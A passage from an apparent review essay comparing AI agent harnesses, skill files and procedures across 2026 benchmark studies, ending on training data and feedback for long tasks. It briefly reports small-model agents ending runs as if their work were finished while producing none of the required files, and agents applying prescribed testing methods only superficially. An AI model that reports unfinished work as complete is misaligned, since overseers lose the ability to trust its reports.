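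A small outside test shows how a preset time limit can make models fail. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) compared a prescriptive harness with a minimal one, running Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 through eight tasks twice in each harness. The prescriptive harness required the models to explore, plan, implement and verify, and stopped every command after 20 seconds. One task involved a build that takes 35 seconds. With the fixed limit, the models spent 8 to 10 turns trying to get around it and succeeded in one of four attempts. When they could choose the limit, they set a longer one and succeeded every time, in three turns.

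Both harnesses passed the other seven tasks, and the minimal one was 13% to 17% cheaper. Haiku also did better with less structure, so these tests did not show the reversal. Alfred and Bob think their tasks were too easy for a weaker model to need help. They designed the build task to hit the time limit, so its result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### Machine-learning engineering

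*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested much longer jobs using MLE-bench, whose tasks come from past competitions on the data-science website Kaggle. The agent gets a competition's data, builds a machine-learning system and submits predictions for a hidden test set. It earns a medal if its predictions score well enough against the human leaderboard.

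Developers have built elaborate harnesses for such work, with search trees, populations of competing programs and teams of specialised agents. Their published results are hard to compare because they used different models and hardware. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore kept the same model, hardware (one A100 graphics card) and time limit throughout and changed one part of the harness at a time.

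By far the largest gain came from letting the model use a computer. In one version, the model received a description of the data and wrote a complete program in a single reply. The harness ran the program and returned any errors. In the other, the model could look at the data, run code and debug it in one continuous session. Direct access to the computer greatly improved the results of two strong open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and helped the weaker Gemma 4.

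The most valuable change was adding a shell, which complicates the idea that less structure is better. But a shell gives the model more ways to act without prescribing how to use them. Much of the older structure existed because a model that could only write text needed an outside program to run its code, report errors and keep track of earlier attempts.

Once the model had a shell, further additions did not significantly improve its results. The researchers tried four rules for choosing the next step during a 24-hour run: improve the latest solution, improve the best one, balance good solutions against little-explored ones, or start over. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest average difference was 2.71 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to +6.60.

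They then dropped the rules and let a single session run for the whole 24 hours. The harness provided tools for registering submissions, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background, and it prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped. This version, called Malena, won significantly more medals than any of the four search rules, although its average percentile was statistically indistinguishable from that of two of them.

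Adding more agents didn't help either. The table shows the share of GLM 5.2 runs that earned a medal on 14 of the tasks. The middle column counts the submission that scored best in the agents' own validation, and the last column counts the best submission they made.

| Version of Malena | Medal rate, chosen submission | Medal rate, best submission |
|---|---|---|
| Single session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
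| Encouraged to delegate to subagents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three sessions in parallel | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three in parallel, exchanging messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The three agents that exchanged messages did much worse than a single session, mainly because selecting a submission by their own validation scores often led to the wrong choice. They also shared one machine, so they may have competed for its resources.

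The researchers next compared Malena with four published harnesses for machine-learning work. With GLM 5.2, Malena won a medal on 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the others. They also used NatureBench, a set of 40 open research problems, and counted how often an agent's best run surpassed the published state of the art. With GLM 5.2, Malena did so on 21.7% of problems, against 17.5% for AiScientist, a harness that coordinates several agent sessions. With Kimi K3, the two were nearly level, with Malena at 26.7% and AiScientist at 27.1%.

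However, Malena's model calls with GLM 5.2 cost $12.12 per run, about six times AiScientist's $1.95. This difference matters less than it seems, because renting the graphics card for 24 hours costs $24 to $85. Malena's single session sends the whole growing history back to the model at every turn, whereas AiScientist keeps starting new, shorter sessions. A minimal harness can therefore cost more if nothing trims the history. Freehand leaves the trimming to the model, which may partly explain why it was cheaper.

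### Has training taken over the harness's work?

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, now prepares models to do the work that designers once gave to the harness. In the logged runs, the harness had no search procedure, and the models organised a search themselves. They built one general pipeline and spent most of the run testing changes to it, reusing saved models and code. They spread their effort across the stages of the work at first, then concentrated on raising the score, for example by combining several models. They also kept trying techniques that were rare in other harnesses' runs, rather than only repeating a few standard ones.

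The suggestion fits two other results. Final versions of DeepSeek's V4 models gained more from direct access to a computer than their preview versions did. MLEvolve, which imposes a search tree, scored better on average with Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in the comparison with published harnesses, although the confidence intervals overlap.

But the experiment does not show that post-training is the cause. That would require comparing the same model with and without the relevant training. The DeepSeek comparison only approximates this, because a preview and a final version can differ in other ways. The evidence that the extra machinery is redundant is stronger. Brilliantov and colleagues cite similar evidence from software engineering, where Sghaier and co-workers tested 35 releases of coding harnesses with a fixed model and found no statistically significant improvement.

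### Plans, tools and memory

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated several of the things that Freehand changes together. It kept the agent loop fixed and varied planning, tools and memory across 176 settings. The models were Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters and Mistral-Medium-3.5 at 128 billion. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, which involves fixing reported problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers command-line work.

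To test planning, the researchers told the model to write a plan before acting, showed it the current plan at every turn and gave it a tool for changing the plan. Weaker models succeeded more often with a plan because they kept working long enough to attempt a fix, but each run cost more. Stronger models succeeded about as often with or without a plan, but with one they did less redundant checking after a fix, so each run cost less. A written procedure can therefore be worth keeping because it saves money, even after it stops improving results. This is an exception to Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that the best harness for a strong model is the one that leaves the most decisions to the model.

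Fan and colleagues compared a full set of tools, with separate ones for reading, editing and searching files, with a shell alone. Models that were poor at using the shell did better with the full set. Models that were good at it worked effectively with the shell alone and cost much less, especially on command-line tasks, because they could combine several operations in one command. The balance between accuracy and cost also depended on the type of task. A designer therefore can't choose tools based on a model's overall strength alone. The full set also checked edited code for errors automatically, so the two setups differed in more than the number of tools.

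Memory handling helped less as the context window grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Without memory handling, runs ended when the window filled up. The most efficient method first replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders, then summarised only if that didn't free enough space. Models could also retrieve outputs that the harness had removed, but they rarely did, and this option did not improve accuracy.

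### Very small models

For models much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, the harness can determine whether the agent produces anything at all. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested four models in five harnesses. The models had 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each of the 18 tasks required the agent to leave files on disk, and a program scored only those files.

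Mingbird, the paper's own harness, had the highest average score at every model size. Its lead ranged from 0.075 over the strongest rival with the largest model to 0.819 over the weakest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Of the 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as if the work were finished. All the required files were missing in 6% of runs with Mingbird and 69% of runs with mini-SWE-agent, a compact harness whose only tool is a shell.

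Mini-SWE-agent, which dates from 2025, gives the model just a bare shell. *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (Zmiev, 2026) reports that by October 2026, with strong models, it matched or beat Claude Code and Codex on DeepSWE, a software benchmark. This design works only if the model can use a shell reliably, and very small models often can't.

Wang and Huang misjudged which part of their harness, Mingbird, mattered most. They designed it around a final check that inspects the files before a job is accepted as finished. But turning off all six of its executable checks changed the average score by at most 0.117, and every confidence interval included zero. With the smallest model, removing a simpler rule that stops an agent from repeating the same action lowered the average score by 0.411, and eight of the 18 tasks ended with no files.

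A weaker model can benefit from structure that people didn't build. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports that two models gained 25 and 32 points on a set of chemistry problems when they used a harness evolved by a program instead of mini-SWE-agent.

### Is it really the model's strength that matters?

The Freehand result suggests that the stronger a model is, the less structure it needs. Other comparisons support this only loosely. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines data from the company Ramp, which ran coding models in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. The table shows the models with the largest and smallest losses, ordered by their score on a general ability index.

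| Model | Ability index | Tasks solved, own harness | Tasks solved, shell only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

micjm points out that the two strongest models lost little or nothing without their own harness. But GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, and one lost 9.8 points while the other lost 0.8. General ability can't explain that difference, which may come from how each developer trained its model.

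In a study covered by Wang and Huang's review, Starace predicted that better models would depend less on the harness. Starace then ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, but on the harder questions the most capable model gained the most from the harness. Another comparison, of ten models, found that more capable models benefited less from a fuller harness when repairing a reported fault, but more on open-ended software work.

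One explanation is that a model's strength matters only relative to the task. A frontier model may need no help with an ordinary bug but still benefit from structure on a problem near the limit of its ability, where a weak model fails with or without structure. The harness can still make a large difference to a frontier model. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another, according to Huxiu's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026).

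### Does each new model make the last workflow useless?

The developer Stanislav Zmiev argues that software engineers have already lived through the bitter lesson several times. He says people invent a workflow to get around a weakness in current models, then keep using it for months after a newer model has overcome the weakness, by which time the workflow holds the model back. He says that OpenAI's o1 made it pointless to ask models to reason step by step, that GPT-5.4 could keep track of a long list of tasks without a separate planning mode, and that Opus 5.5 then removed the need for the popular practice of having a cheap model do the work and ask a better one for decisions. He also thinks workflows are becoming obsolete faster and faster.

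Zmiev limits this claim to frontier models and says that many of these workflows still make sense for models of around 27 billion parameters. He also still recommends a skill file for finding out what the user wants. This exception is reasonable because a model can't learn from training what a particular user has in mind.

Zmiev's history resembles Martin's experience with the report-writing workflow, and it plausibly describes what engineers have stopped doing. It does not measure how much each workflow still helped when they dropped it. Zmiev relies partly on an experiment by Dan Luu for evidence that current models do worse with added instructions.

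In *agentic testing*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust program for Zstd, a file-compression format, always using Codex as the harness. He compared 26 prompts and also tried four skill files. Most of the prompts named a testing technique or tool, such as "Use test-driven development", and one added no instructions. He ran each version 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

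The prompt with no extra instructions did well above average, and no technique did much better than the rest. Test-driven development, in which the programmer writes the tests before the code, did poorly, as Luu had predicted with 55% confidence. The three skill files that Codex had recommended also did poorly. Zmiev therefore reports the result correctly, although Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from how the techniques ranked.

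Luu's explanation is less favourable to Zmiev's argument. He thinks the agents are bad at testing, with or without instructions. When he told them to use a technique, they usually applied it only superficially. Agents using Verus, a tool for proving that code is correct, proved trivial facts unrelated to the likely bugs. Of 160 agents using QuickCheck, which tests a program against general properties, 63 checked only one property. Of the agents told to compare independent implementations, none wrote two full ones, and some made the same mistake on both sides of the comparison.

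With the instruction to write tests first, agents had failing tests before they wrote much of the program in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none of 160 without it. The instruction also led them to write about twice as many tests, but those tests more often missed the hard cases.

The experiment shows that naming a method is a poor way to teach it, but not that the model already has a better one. Luu's own skill file, which he wrote to steer the agents away from their usual bad habits, did acceptably, so a more specific procedure might have helped further. He also wonders why AI companies haven't trained models to test software well, since the task seems suited to reinforcement learning. If Sutton is right, such training would eventually outdo a written guide, but on Luu's evidence this had not yet happened for software testing.

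Bad instructions can hurt weaker models too. *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model. Without instructions about testing, the model's changes broke working software 6.08% of the time. Telling it to use test-driven development, which means writing tests before code, made matters worse. How much structure helps a weaker model therefore depends on the kind of structure. A rule that stops an agent from repeating itself is easy to enforce in code, but test-driven development takes skill to carry out.

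### What a win for a minimal harness can show

Developers may have trained a model in a particular harness, which can distort any of these comparisons. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites Polar, a system for running reinforcement learning through existing harnesses. Training improved the same model by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own harness, and by 22.6 points in Codex. A model can evidently do badly in a harness just because it hasn't been trained in it. If a written procedure lowers a frontier model's score, the procedure may be bad, or the model may have been trained to work without it.

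This doesn't always favour the minimal harness. Vendors tune their harnesses to their own models, which should have helped Codex and Claude Code against Freehand. But vendors may also have trained the models extensively in a plain shell, which would have prepared them for Freehand too.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers had a stake in the results. Zeng and colleagues, Brilliantov and colleagues, and Wang and Huang all found that their own harness performed best or about as well as the best, even though Freehand and Malena are minimal and Mingbird adds structure. They may have tuned their own designs more carefully than the alternatives. Brilliantov and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by fixing bugs in the rival harnesses and adjusting their settings.

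Tests by people without a favourite harness tend to find smaller differences between harnesses. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each vendor's own harness with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in its vendor's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in its vendor's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Arjmandi estimates that each solved task cost 30% to 60% more in deepagents with Opus and 20% more with GPT-5.5, although missing usage records leave the Opus comparison unsettled. These models are older than the ones in the Freehand tests, and deepagents isn't a minimal harness. Still, together with Ramp's figures for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the result suggests that for strong models on coding tasks g(C) is closer to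 zero than to a large negative number.

Most of the tasks have hidden tests or known answers. Learned procedures should do best on such tasks, because an agent can often run similar checks on its own work and developers can use similar tasks for outcome training. The results are weaker evidence about a battery report, where the agent can't run a test to find out whether it has overlooked an important study.

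Even a fair win for a minimal harness shows only that the model has a good enough procedure in its weights. The model could have learned that procedure from outcomes or copied it from people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes harness distillation, in which developers use a specialised harness to guide a model during training until it behaves the same way without the harness, which they then discard. If engineers had written that harness by hand, the model would later do well in a minimal harness by using a procedure that people designed.

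The "post-training" in Brilliantov and colleagues' hypothesis is just as ambiguous, because it can include both imitation and reinforcement learning. For example, late in some runs, the models started using pseudo-labelling, training a system on its own predictions for unlabelled data. Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as independent rediscovery, and the harness didn't instruct the models to do it. But pseudo-labelling is a well-known trick among Kaggle competitors, and the models may well have learned it from their training data.

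## Where do supplied procedures still help strong models?

The Freehand results suggest that strong models do best when the harness leaves most decisions to them. But in other experiments from 2026, strong models did better with a procedure that people had added. Such a procedure might supply knowledge the model lacks, get the model to use knowledge it already has, or make it use more computation. The last two explanations are consistent with Sutton's argument, because he recommends using more computation and a model can learn from outcomes to make better use of what it knows. If the model lacks the knowledge, written human expertise will stay useful for longer.

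### An instruction to stop and a script to restart

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested how much difference one instruction can make. The agent, Codex with a small control script, kept the same code and tools in three environments: the visual games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover; the grid labyrinths of AGI Maze; and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

One version of the prompt included the line "Continue working until you have completed your task." The other told the agent to continue while it was confident, but to stop and report any problem or doubt. The script just resumed the conversation without anyone reading these reports, reminded the model of its goal and suggested that it reread the description of the environment if it needed to.

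Rodionov ran two models at two levels of reasoning effort each. On ARC-AGI-3, where the score combines levels completed with the number of actions taken, the stop-and-report instruction raised the average by 1.37 to 7.29 points. On AGI Maze it raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, although Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 alone. On Terminal-Bench the changes ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points, with no consistent direction. Each figure is an average of only two or three repetitions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

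Rodionov also ran an agent specialised for ARC-AGI-3. It sorts observations by level and attempt, keeps a written account of how the game works, and lets a script restart lost games. None of this adds game rules or solutions. The general agent had the same information and could have organised it the same way.

To measure the effect of one of these procedures, Rodionov added only the restart script to the stop-and-report version. The general agent already had a written rule to reset the game after losing and otherwise avoid resetting. In the new version, the prompt forbade the agent to reset, and the script reset the game after each loss. The table shows the ARC-AGI-3 scores, with token use in brackets, in millions and weighted roughly by price.

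| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With restart script | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 (9.4) | 34.86 (14.2) | 45.92 (42.2) | 53.19 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 (16.1) | 52.36 (20.2) | 61.44 (45.5) | 71.11 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81 (16.3) | 77.33 (16.6) | 84.59 (18.4) | 92.24 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59 (15.3) | 90.96 (18.0) | 93.31 (18.9) | 97.85 (26.3) |

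The script recovered about 34% to 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report version and the specialised agent. So the agent did not get the rule's full benefit just from having it in writing. But the script also made the agent stop and report every lost game, so it got the reminder of its goal each time, which may account for part of the gain.

The specialised agent's lead over the stop-and-report version fell from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. Sutton's argument predicts this convergence, but the stop-and-report version's score of 91 with Sol also left little room for a bigger lead. The specialised procedures recovered 28% of the points that the stop-and-report version missed in the weakest configuration and 76% in the strongest.

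In every row, the agents with higher scores also cost more. Stop-and-report alone cost between 2% and 52% more than the baseline. The extra computation may have caused the gains, or it may have resulted from them, because an agent that reaches more levels has more work to do. Rodionov says the experiments can't separate the effect of better use of information and procedures from that of additional or differently allocated computation. But the total amount of computation is unlikely to explain all of the gains, since stop-and-report gained 6.5 points with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort while using less than 2% more tokens.

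Another test gave agents relevant experience, which sometimes lowered their scores. Before each AGI Maze labyrinth, the agent worked through seven tutorials, starting with open maps. The tutorials multiplied the total cost by 1.5 to 3.6. With GPT-5.5, scores fell by 2.4 to 8.5 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they rose by about 2.3 points at extra-high effort. At maximum effort, one version of the agent gained slightly and the other lost slightly.

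### What skill files add, and where

Skill files are a more common way to supply procedure. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help on 87 tasks, each with skill files selected by people and a program that checks the result. The study ran 18 combinations of model and harness with and without the files. With them, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. GPT-5.5 in Codex, one of the strongest combinations, rose from 46.8% to 66.5%.

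| Domain | Gain in points | Pass rate without and with skill files |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science (14 tasks) | 28.8 | from 42.0% to 70.8% |
| Media production (5 tasks) | 24.1 | from 23.3% to 47.4% |
| Cybersecurity (7 tasks) | 18.9 | from 29.5% to 48.4% |
| Industrial and physical systems (14 tasks) | 15.7 | from 23.9% to 39.6% |
| Finance and economics (9 tasks) | 14.2 | from 19.1% to 33.3% |
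| Office work (14 tasks) | 12.6 | from 40.5% to 53.0% |
| Software engineering (16 tasks) | 11.6 | from 37.6% to 49.2% |
| Mathematics and operations research (8 tasks) | 9.7 | from 45.7% to 55.4% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the files helped most where the training data contained few examples of the necessary procedures. Software and mathematics, which gained least, also have the most checkable tasks for outcome training. This may help explain why the files helped in SkillsBench while extra machinery added little in the machine-learning experiments of Brilliantov and colleagues. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that skill files nearly doubled two agents' average improvement on scientific machine-learning problems, from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4. With the files, the agents tried ideas more closely tied to the science behind each problem.

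SkillsBench probably overstates how much a typical skill file helps. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which the conditions made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues did not compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length. Even so, models did worse with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some files prescribed a needlessly heavy method, and others displaced a better one that the model would have used by default. Tasks with short or standard-length files gained about 20 points on average, while those with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7 points.

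When models had to write the files themselves before starting a task, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files, in three combinations of model and harness. Sometimes the files contained mistakes stated confidently. But sometimes the model never opened the files, or writing them used up effort it needed for the task, so the deficit doesn't measure the quality of the files alone. The result also applies only to files written in one go. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of SkillsBench tasks with files optimised by a program, against 56.4% with files selected by people.

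Many skill files come with scripts, so part of their benefit may come from running good code. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested documents and tools separately on financial tasks. Across eight models, documents alone raised the average score by 5.6 points and tools alone raised it by 19.5. Adding documents to the tools lowered some scores, because agents had only 12 turns and spent some of them reading.

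Documents seemed to help most with identifying the risks in a portfolio, but much of that gain came from showing models how to word the answer. The score rose from 2.3 to 38.2 with a document that listed the exact labels the scoring program accepted. After Bek and colleagues corrected the scoring, the gain from the full package on this task fell from 37.6 to 7.9 points, measured on six of the models.

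### Do the newest models still gain?

A November experiment found that even recent models benefit from expert knowledge. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, try 30 times in a row to improve expert skill files without testing them. The revised files lowered the average pass rate on SkillsBench from 40.2% to 25.7%.

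To find out what the models had removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten files from a one-sentence description of the topic and checked which items in the expert's file also appeared in them. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten survived, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the lost items that the model had never written recovered 8.8 of the points lost on SkillsBench, and restoring the others recovered 4.4. Restoring everything recovered 10.2, so the amount of text mattered less than its content.

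These results suggest that an expert's file is valuable mainly for what the model wouldn't have written itself. But a model may know something even if it leaves it out ten times. Guo and colleagues also kept the expert's file intact, marked the items that the model never wrote, and added a note telling the agent to follow them exactly. This raised the pass rate by 4.8 points on average and by 5.7 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, even though the agent already had every item.

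Evidence on the most capable models is limited. *ScienceCUA* (2026) reports that a library of skill files raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on scientific software tasks only from 75.19% to 77.30%. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of automated research, GPT-6 Sol retrieved about half a skill per prompt on average, while the weaker gpt-oss-120b retrieved six or seven and gained more from better management of the library.

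*SkillForgeBench* (2026), by contrast, found that stronger models gained more from skill files than weaker ones did when an agent had to satisfy every requirement of a task at once. A weak model may follow most of a file and still miss one requirement. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to compare models including Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, but it has only four tasks so far and no published results.

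### Having information and using it

An agent can have the right file and still not benefit from it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench under increasingly realistic conditions. It passed 55.4% of the tasks when they gave it the benchmark's files and told it to load them all, 51.2% when it could choose which to load, and 43.5% when irrelevant files were mixed in. When it had to search a collection of 34,000 public files that did not include the benchmark's own, it passed 38.4%, only three points more than with no files.

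When Opus could choose which files to load, it loaded all the relevant ones in only 49% of its attempts. Kimi K2.5 loaded files much more often, but telling it to load all of them made no difference. So a model has to apply the contents of a file as well as load it.

*MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap on medical tasks such as calculating risk scores and screening studies for a review. Averaged over nine models in two harnesses, agents solved 19.4% of the tasks without a skill file, 38.4% when they could decide how to use one, and 82.3% when the prompt told them to read the file and carry out its steps. That prompt contained no medical knowledge, so the additional 44 points came from applying a file the agents already had.

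The size of this gap isn't typical, because Hua and colleagues chose many of the tasks to show it. They kept public benchmark tasks only if a model failed when left to decide for itself and succeeded when told to use the file. But this selection doesn't explain the difference between the harnesses. When left to decide for themselves, the same nine models solved 26.5% of the tasks in Claude Code and 50.3% in Codex. When told to use the file, they did about equally well in both.

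For the battery agent, the equivalent would be a skill file with an instruction to check whether a fire test used a fully charged cell. If the agent opens the file, agrees with it and still compares a fully charged cell with a half-charged one, a longer file won't help, but a required field for the state of charge in every entry of its notes might.

### Stellar Colosseum

Some harnesses prescribe the whole course of a project. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google Research built for long proofs in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It divides the work among several roles by calling a language model with different instructions for each.

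Explorers first propose strategies without trying to write a proof. Each proposal includes a main route, up to two alternatives and the hardest obstacle. A critic then looks for counterexamples and hidden assumptions in each proposal. Aggregators each take a random sample of up to five proposals, with their criticisms, and write an improved proposal, which gets its own critic. On the benchmarks, the number of proposals falls from 32 to 16, 8, 5 and then 1. The criticisms stay attached so that an objection isn't lost just because most proposals don't address it.

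A readiness gate then checks whether the surviving strategy is definite enough to build a proof on, and exploration continues until it is. Next, a decomposer divides the proof into sections and records their dependencies. Solvers write the independent sections in parallel, and a reviewer checks each one and sends back only the faulty ones.

Finally, a verifier runs several independent reviews of the complete proof, and a fatal error found in any one of them is enough for rejection. The harness then revises the proof or goes back to exploration. A curator saves useful lemmas and failed approaches for later rounds.

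Colosseum contributed to several new results, including one on coresets, which are small weighted samples that can stand in for a large dataset. For one family of problems with a parameter p above 2, the new proof reduced the required coreset size from scaling as 1/εᵖ to scaling as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. In a separate run, Colosseum explored Erdős's unit-distance problem for 15 rounds without internet access and arrived at the central approach of OpenAI's earlier disproof.

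Lin and colleagues also tested it on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from recent conference papers. An automatic grader with access to the published proofs marked the answers.

| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink alone | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro alone, maximum effort | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Colosseum | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Colosseum | 55.0% |
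| Choice between the two Colosseum proofs | 71.0% |

The harness raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by almost 24 points, but it used far more computation. One round of exploration produces 62 proposals, each with a critic, which takes roughly 124 model calls before work on the proof begins. DeepThink, a version of Gemini that spends much longer on each answer, came within two points of Colosseum without dividing the labour. Without such a harness, GPT-5.6 Pro, a stronger model, beat both single-model versions of Colosseum.

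A simple use of computation also raised the score by 16 points over the better of the two runs, as the last row of the table shows. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro proof, and the system submitted that proof if Flash judged it correct in at least five of them. Otherwise it submitted the other proof. Choosing between the proofs helped partly because the two models tended to fail on different theorems.

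A fair test would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same total number of tokens, counting every critic, retry and failed round, but have it use them in simpler ways. It could write many independent proofs and choose one by critique, or work on a single proof in a minimal harness until the budget ran out. The researchers could also remove one part of Colosseum at a time, such as the readiness gate, and spend the saved tokens on more proposals. They would need to repeat these tests at several budgets, because the best method might change from many short attempts to a structured search as the budget grows. Lin and colleagues similarly note that a planned version that distributes computation adaptively would need matched budgets to distinguish the effect of better allocation from that of more computation.

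Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 213 of 222 CodeForces problems without running any code and 218 when it could compile and test its programs. Compiling and testing gave the model new evidence about whether its programs worked, which more reasoning alone might not have supplied.

### Which explanation fits which case?

The procedures that helped were specific enough that models couldn't easily follow them only superficially. A skill file might give the address of a data source or the exact condition under which a formula applies. The restart script carried out its rule in code, and Colosseum doesn't begin a proof until a strategy passes the gate. Most of Luu's prompts only named a technique. The fixed time limit in Alfred and Bob's test was also specific, but it did harm. It overrode a decision that the models made well, whereas the helpful procedures dealt with decisions that models made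 badly on their own.

Missing knowledge best explains why skill files help when they contain details a model wouldn't write itself, and more computation doesn't easily replace those details. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) gave three models skill files made from a stronger model's successful runs, and their pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points at every level of reasoning effort. However, the files came from runs on the same tasks, so they may have contained something close to the solutions. The researchers also work for Zep AI, which sells the service that made the files.

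Unused knowledge better explains the medical results, and probably much of the gain from the restart script. Extra computation remains the simplest explanation for Colosseum's success until somebody runs the matched comparison. If that explanation is right, Colosseum is a hand-built way of doing what Sutton recommends, and its success is little evidence for the value of the human research method it follows.

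These differences also affect which procedures training can replace. Agents already sometimes reset games at the right moment, or open a relevant file and follow it, so outcome training can make these habits more reliable. But if a model never produces a certain formula, developers have to add it to the training data or keep supplying it in a file.

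## Is there enough data and feedback to train for long work that is hard to score?

Outcome training can make an agent better at using methods it already has, but it needs tasks to practise on, a verifier to score them and a model that succeeds at least occasionally. Mathematics competitions and command-line exercises meet these conditions easily, whereas a six-month engineering project or a battery report does not. In 2025 several writers argued that this would delay training for long work, perhaps by decades. If so, hand-built procedures would stay useful for longer than Sutton's lesson suggests. Suitable tasks and feedback have turned out to be scarce and expensive, but in software the shortage has not caused the long delay that some expected.

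### Few records of how long projects were done

AI 2027 forecast that AI would outperform expert programmers by March 2027. It extended the trend in time horizons until an agent could carry out projects that take a person six months. The long-form data argument, made in reply in 2025, was that companies had almost nothing to train such an agent on.

An agent that is months into a software project has to consider the code, past experiments, error reports, feedback and the organisation's goals. That is at least a million tokens, and models in 2025 handled long inputs badly. GPT-4.1 accepted a million tokens, but its accuracy on simple recall tasks fell to 60% at 128,000. Developers could have an agent look things up or summarise its history, but the existing methods followed crude rules, such as compressing the oldest text first. A model would have to learn what to keep, which would require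 examples of long work.

The right training examples would be workflow records, which contain the whole sequence of inputs, drafts, data and feedback that led to a result. Public text contains many finished results but hardly any such records. The argument for why this matters is based on two imaginary datasets. One contains only finished research papers, and the other adds the earlier papers that each author drew on. A model could learn from either dataset that a paper's literature review shapes its experiment, but it could learn only from the second that earlier experiments inspire new ones. When planning new research, a model trained on the first dataset would rely too much on literature reviews and too little on earlier experimental designs.

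On this view, training on documents of a few thousand tokens shouldn't prepare a model to work reliably over a million tokens, just as a model that had seen only three-word phrases wouldn't be expected to write a coherent 300-word paragraph. Models can't write the missing records of long work themselves, because they can't yet do such work well. Companies would have to pay people to record how they work, which might add between a few years and several decades to the forecast.

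The two datasets are a thought experiment, and the second would be fairly easy to build from the papers' reference lists. It is much harder to recover what nobody wrote down, such as why a battery researcher gave up on a source after two pages. The argument also depends on the assumption that models learn long work mainly by imitation. In outcome training, the agent produces its own records, and the verifier sorts the good from the bad. How far this makes up for the shortage depends on how much an agent can learn from the verifier's decision.

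### How much can a pass or fail teach?

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent completes a task with probability p, the pass or fail at the end of a rollout carries, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

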